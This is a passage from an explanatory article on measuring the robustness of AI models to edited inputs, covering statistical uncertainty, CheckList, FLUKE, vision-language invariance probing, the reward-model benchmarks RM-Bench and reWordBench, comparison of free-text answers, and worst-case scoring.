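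Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different items in the same group, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of items. The sum covers all such pairs in every group. If items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the uncertainty grows. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

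Joint accuracy already gives each group a single score. With a joint accuracy of 60%, 100 independent groups give a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and 400 give about five. Groups can be related, for example when a tester makes several sets of edits to the same puzzle. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles this by repeatedly drawing whole clusters of related groups at random from the results and recalculating the score.

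Simple formulas for uncertainty can fail on small tests. If a model passes all 30 groups, the usual formula gives an uncertainty of zero, even though a model that passes only 90% of groups would also pass all 30 about 4% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends Bayesian methods, including one designed for clustered questions.

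Extra runs cannot replace extra items. In one of Miller's examples, four runs per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. To compare two models, a tester should calculate the difference between them on each group and average those differences. This removes variation caused by some groups being harder for both models. In an example where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it halves the variance. (Miller gives a reduction of one third, but the numbers in the example lead to one half.)

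### Tests that already include both kinds of edit

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one skill at a time. Its minimum functionality tests are simple labelled examples of a skill, such as handling negation. Its invariance tests use edits that should leave the output unchanged, and its directional tests use edits that should change the output in a particular way.

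Two of its tests on pairs of Quora questions are closely matched. One replaces a person's name in both questions, which should not affect whether they are duplicates, and the other replaces it in only one, which should make them non-duplicates.

| Edit | Correct response | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name replaced in both questions | Output stays the same | 11.8% | 9.4% |
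| Name replaced in one question | "Not duplicates" | 35.1% | 30.1% |

Both models were about 91% accurate on ordinary questions. They failed more often when only one name changed, which suggests that their answers depended too little on names.

Some directional tests cannot detect undersensitivity. One adds a sentence such as "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline, and the model fails only if its sentiment score becomes more positive by over 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 34.6% of the time, which is a real defect, but a model that ignored the added sentence would always pass. To detect undersensitivity, the test would have to require a new label or a minimum change in the right direction.

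Invariance and directional tests compare outputs with each other, so Ribeiro and colleagues could use unlabelled tweets. But a model can pass these tests by giving the same wrong answer twice.

FLUKE does use labels. Let oᵢ be 1 if the model is right about original item i and 0 if it is wrong, and let mᵢ be the same for the edited version. The "unrobustness" score is

U = 100 × average of |mᵢ − oᵢ|

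The formula counts every item on which the model is right about one version and wrong about the other. Otmakhova and colleagues include cases in which a wrong answer becomes right, because the model's success still depends on the wording. If an edit changes the true label, the model has to change its answer to stay correct, so the same formula covers edits that change the label and edits that preserve it.

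The binary example shows why a tester should calculate U separately for each kind of edit. A model that ignores edits has a U of 0 on label-preserving edits and 100 on label-changing ones, and a model that reverses its answer after every edit has the opposite scores. If the two kinds are combined into a single figure, readers can't tell which failure occurred. Like Brittlebench's score, U should also be reported with accuracy, because a model that is wrong about everything has a U of 0.

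On grade-school mathematics problems, negation had far more effect than misspelling:

| Edit | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 1% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Negation | 15% | 15% | 18% | 7% | 9% |

Many of the negations changed the correct answer, and Otmakhova and colleagues attribute the errors to memorisation. U doesn't measure whether a model repeated its original answer, so it isn't enough to confirm this explanation. Each figure comes from about 100 problems, so GPT-5's 7% is about seven problems. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit to expect did not consistently improve its results across the tests.

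Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, keeps the two failures on separate axes. The study covers nine models that, like CLIP, score how well a caption fits a picture. It uses three measures:

- The invariance error is the average amount by which a paraphrase moves the score, up or down.
- The sensitivity gap is the average amount by which the score falls when a program changes an object, colour or number in the caption.
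- The positive rate is the share of these changed captions that score below the original.

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 87% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 91% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 90% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 54% |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47% |

Models spread their scores over different ranges, and halving every score would halve both the invariance error and the gap without changing any ranking. The ratio of the gap to the error is therefore more informative than either number alone. The gap is six times the invariance error for EVA02-CLIP and five times for OpenCLIP. For SigLIP large, a harmless paraphrase moves the score more than a false detail does.

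The SigLIP results are surprising, because these models are good at matching pictures with category names, and choosing between "dog" and "cat" in a caption is a similar task. Lee suggests that their training method is the cause, but it would be worth checking that the test feeds captions to them correctly. The edits are also imperfect, because changing "dog" to "cat" may leave a caption true if the picture contains both animals.

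Lee found a further weakness in CLIP by both paraphrasing a caption and changing a detail. CLIP's positive rate fell from 87% to 75%, while EVA02-CLIP's stayed at 90%. It would therefore be useful to add a fourth version with both kinds of edit to each group.

### Reward models

A reward model, which scores answers during training, should respond to errors and ignore style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of one that did neither. The model scored a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66.

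For each prompt, RM-Bench has a correct and an incorrect response, each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. This allows nine comparisons between a correct response and an incorrect one. The table shows how often three reward models scored the correct response higher.

| Reward model | Correct response more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect response more elaborate |
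|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in every column. Skywork had the best overall average but strongly preferred elaborate responses. Among the 20 best models, SOLAR scored highest in the last column, partly because it favoured plainer responses. In a test that used only elaborate incorrect responses, that preference would have looked like good judgement. Joint accuracy would count a prompt only if the correct response won all nine comparisons, which Skywork can have achieved for at most about 47% of prompts.

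reWordBench concentrates on changes that should not matter. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of edit to an older benchmark, RewardBench, and checked whether reward models still preferred the better of two responses. They scored the ranking because an edit can justify a lower reward without affecting which response is better. Putting both responses in quotation marks, for example, makes both slightly worse in style.

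The edits exposed a shortcut in the original benchmark. In its mathematics problems, every good response put the final answer in a box and every bad one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrased responses similar scores. The table compares its results on two parts of the benchmark with those of a model that had standard training.

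| Part and training | Original | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| Chat, paraphrase training | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Safety, standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Safety, paraphrase training | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |

Paraphrase training reduced the drop in accuracy in both parts, but on safety the resulting model was less accurate both before and after the edits. Choosing a model by the size of the drop alone would favour the worse one. Wu and colleagues therefore say that robustness should be measured alongside quality.

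High accuracy on reWordBench doesn't prove that a reward model can detect small errors. Liu and colleagues point out that older benchmarks often pair a response from a strong language model with one from a weaker model, and the two responses may differ in many ways. RM-Bench tests the detection of small errors more directly by using one-word errors, while reWordBench covers a wider range of harmless edits.

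### Deciding whether two written answers are the same

When answers come from a fixed set of labels, a program can check whether an answer has changed. When answers are written text, the tester must first define when two of them count as the same. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which give the same advice in different words.

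Where possible, the tester should define in advance which parts of an answer matter. For an assistant that writes to customers about refunds, these might be the decision, the amount and the payment date. Two replies then count as the same if all three match, even if their tone differs. For code, the tester can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

Rauba and colleagues use a more general method. They convert each answer into a list of numbers and measure the cosine similarity between lists. They then compare the similarities among answers to the original prompt with the similarities between those answers and the answers to the edited prompt. If the edit has no effect, the two sets should look alike, which a permutation test can check.

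This method needs no correct answers, so it is useful for finding edits worth a closer look. It relies on numerical similarities matching human judgements of meaning, which is risky when one word reverses a decision, because "We can refund you" and "We cannot refund you" share almost all their words. The method can also detect a change in tone when the decision is the same. A tester can check any such measure, including a judge model, on pairs of answers that people have classified as the same or different.

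### Average performance and the worst case

The procedure so far estimates how often a model fails on a typical edit. A shop can use this average, weighted toward common edits, to estimate how many ordinary messages its classifier will misread. If fraudsters can rewrite a message until the classifier accepts it, the shop also needs to search many edits for any that succeed. The search should include label-changing edits, since a fraudster may want a refusal to pass as an approval.

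*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies the worst-case approach to models that write computer code. It gives a model several altered versions of each task and scores it on the worst result. Measured performance fell as the number of versions rose from one to ten. The amount of testing rises in proportion to the number of versions, so the paper recommends five.

A worst-case score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each edit independently has a 5% chance of causing an error, at least one of five edits will do so 23% of the time, and at least one of 20 will do so 64% of the time. Repeated runs of the same prompt can also produce an error by chance, so the tester should run the unedited prompt as many times and record its worst result. A search for errors is also likely to select edits with wrong labels, as audits of attacks on text models found. People therefore need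 to check the labels of the successful edits, because a random sample of all the edits would understate how often those labels are wrong.

Both kinds of score depend on the exact edits. *perturber* notes that researchers usually write their own programs for misspellings and other changes, and small differences between the programs make results hard to compare. It offers 68 fixed definitions so different studies can apply the same edits. These cover only changes meant to preserve meaning, so testers still have to publish their own label-changing edits and the labels people gave the edited texts.
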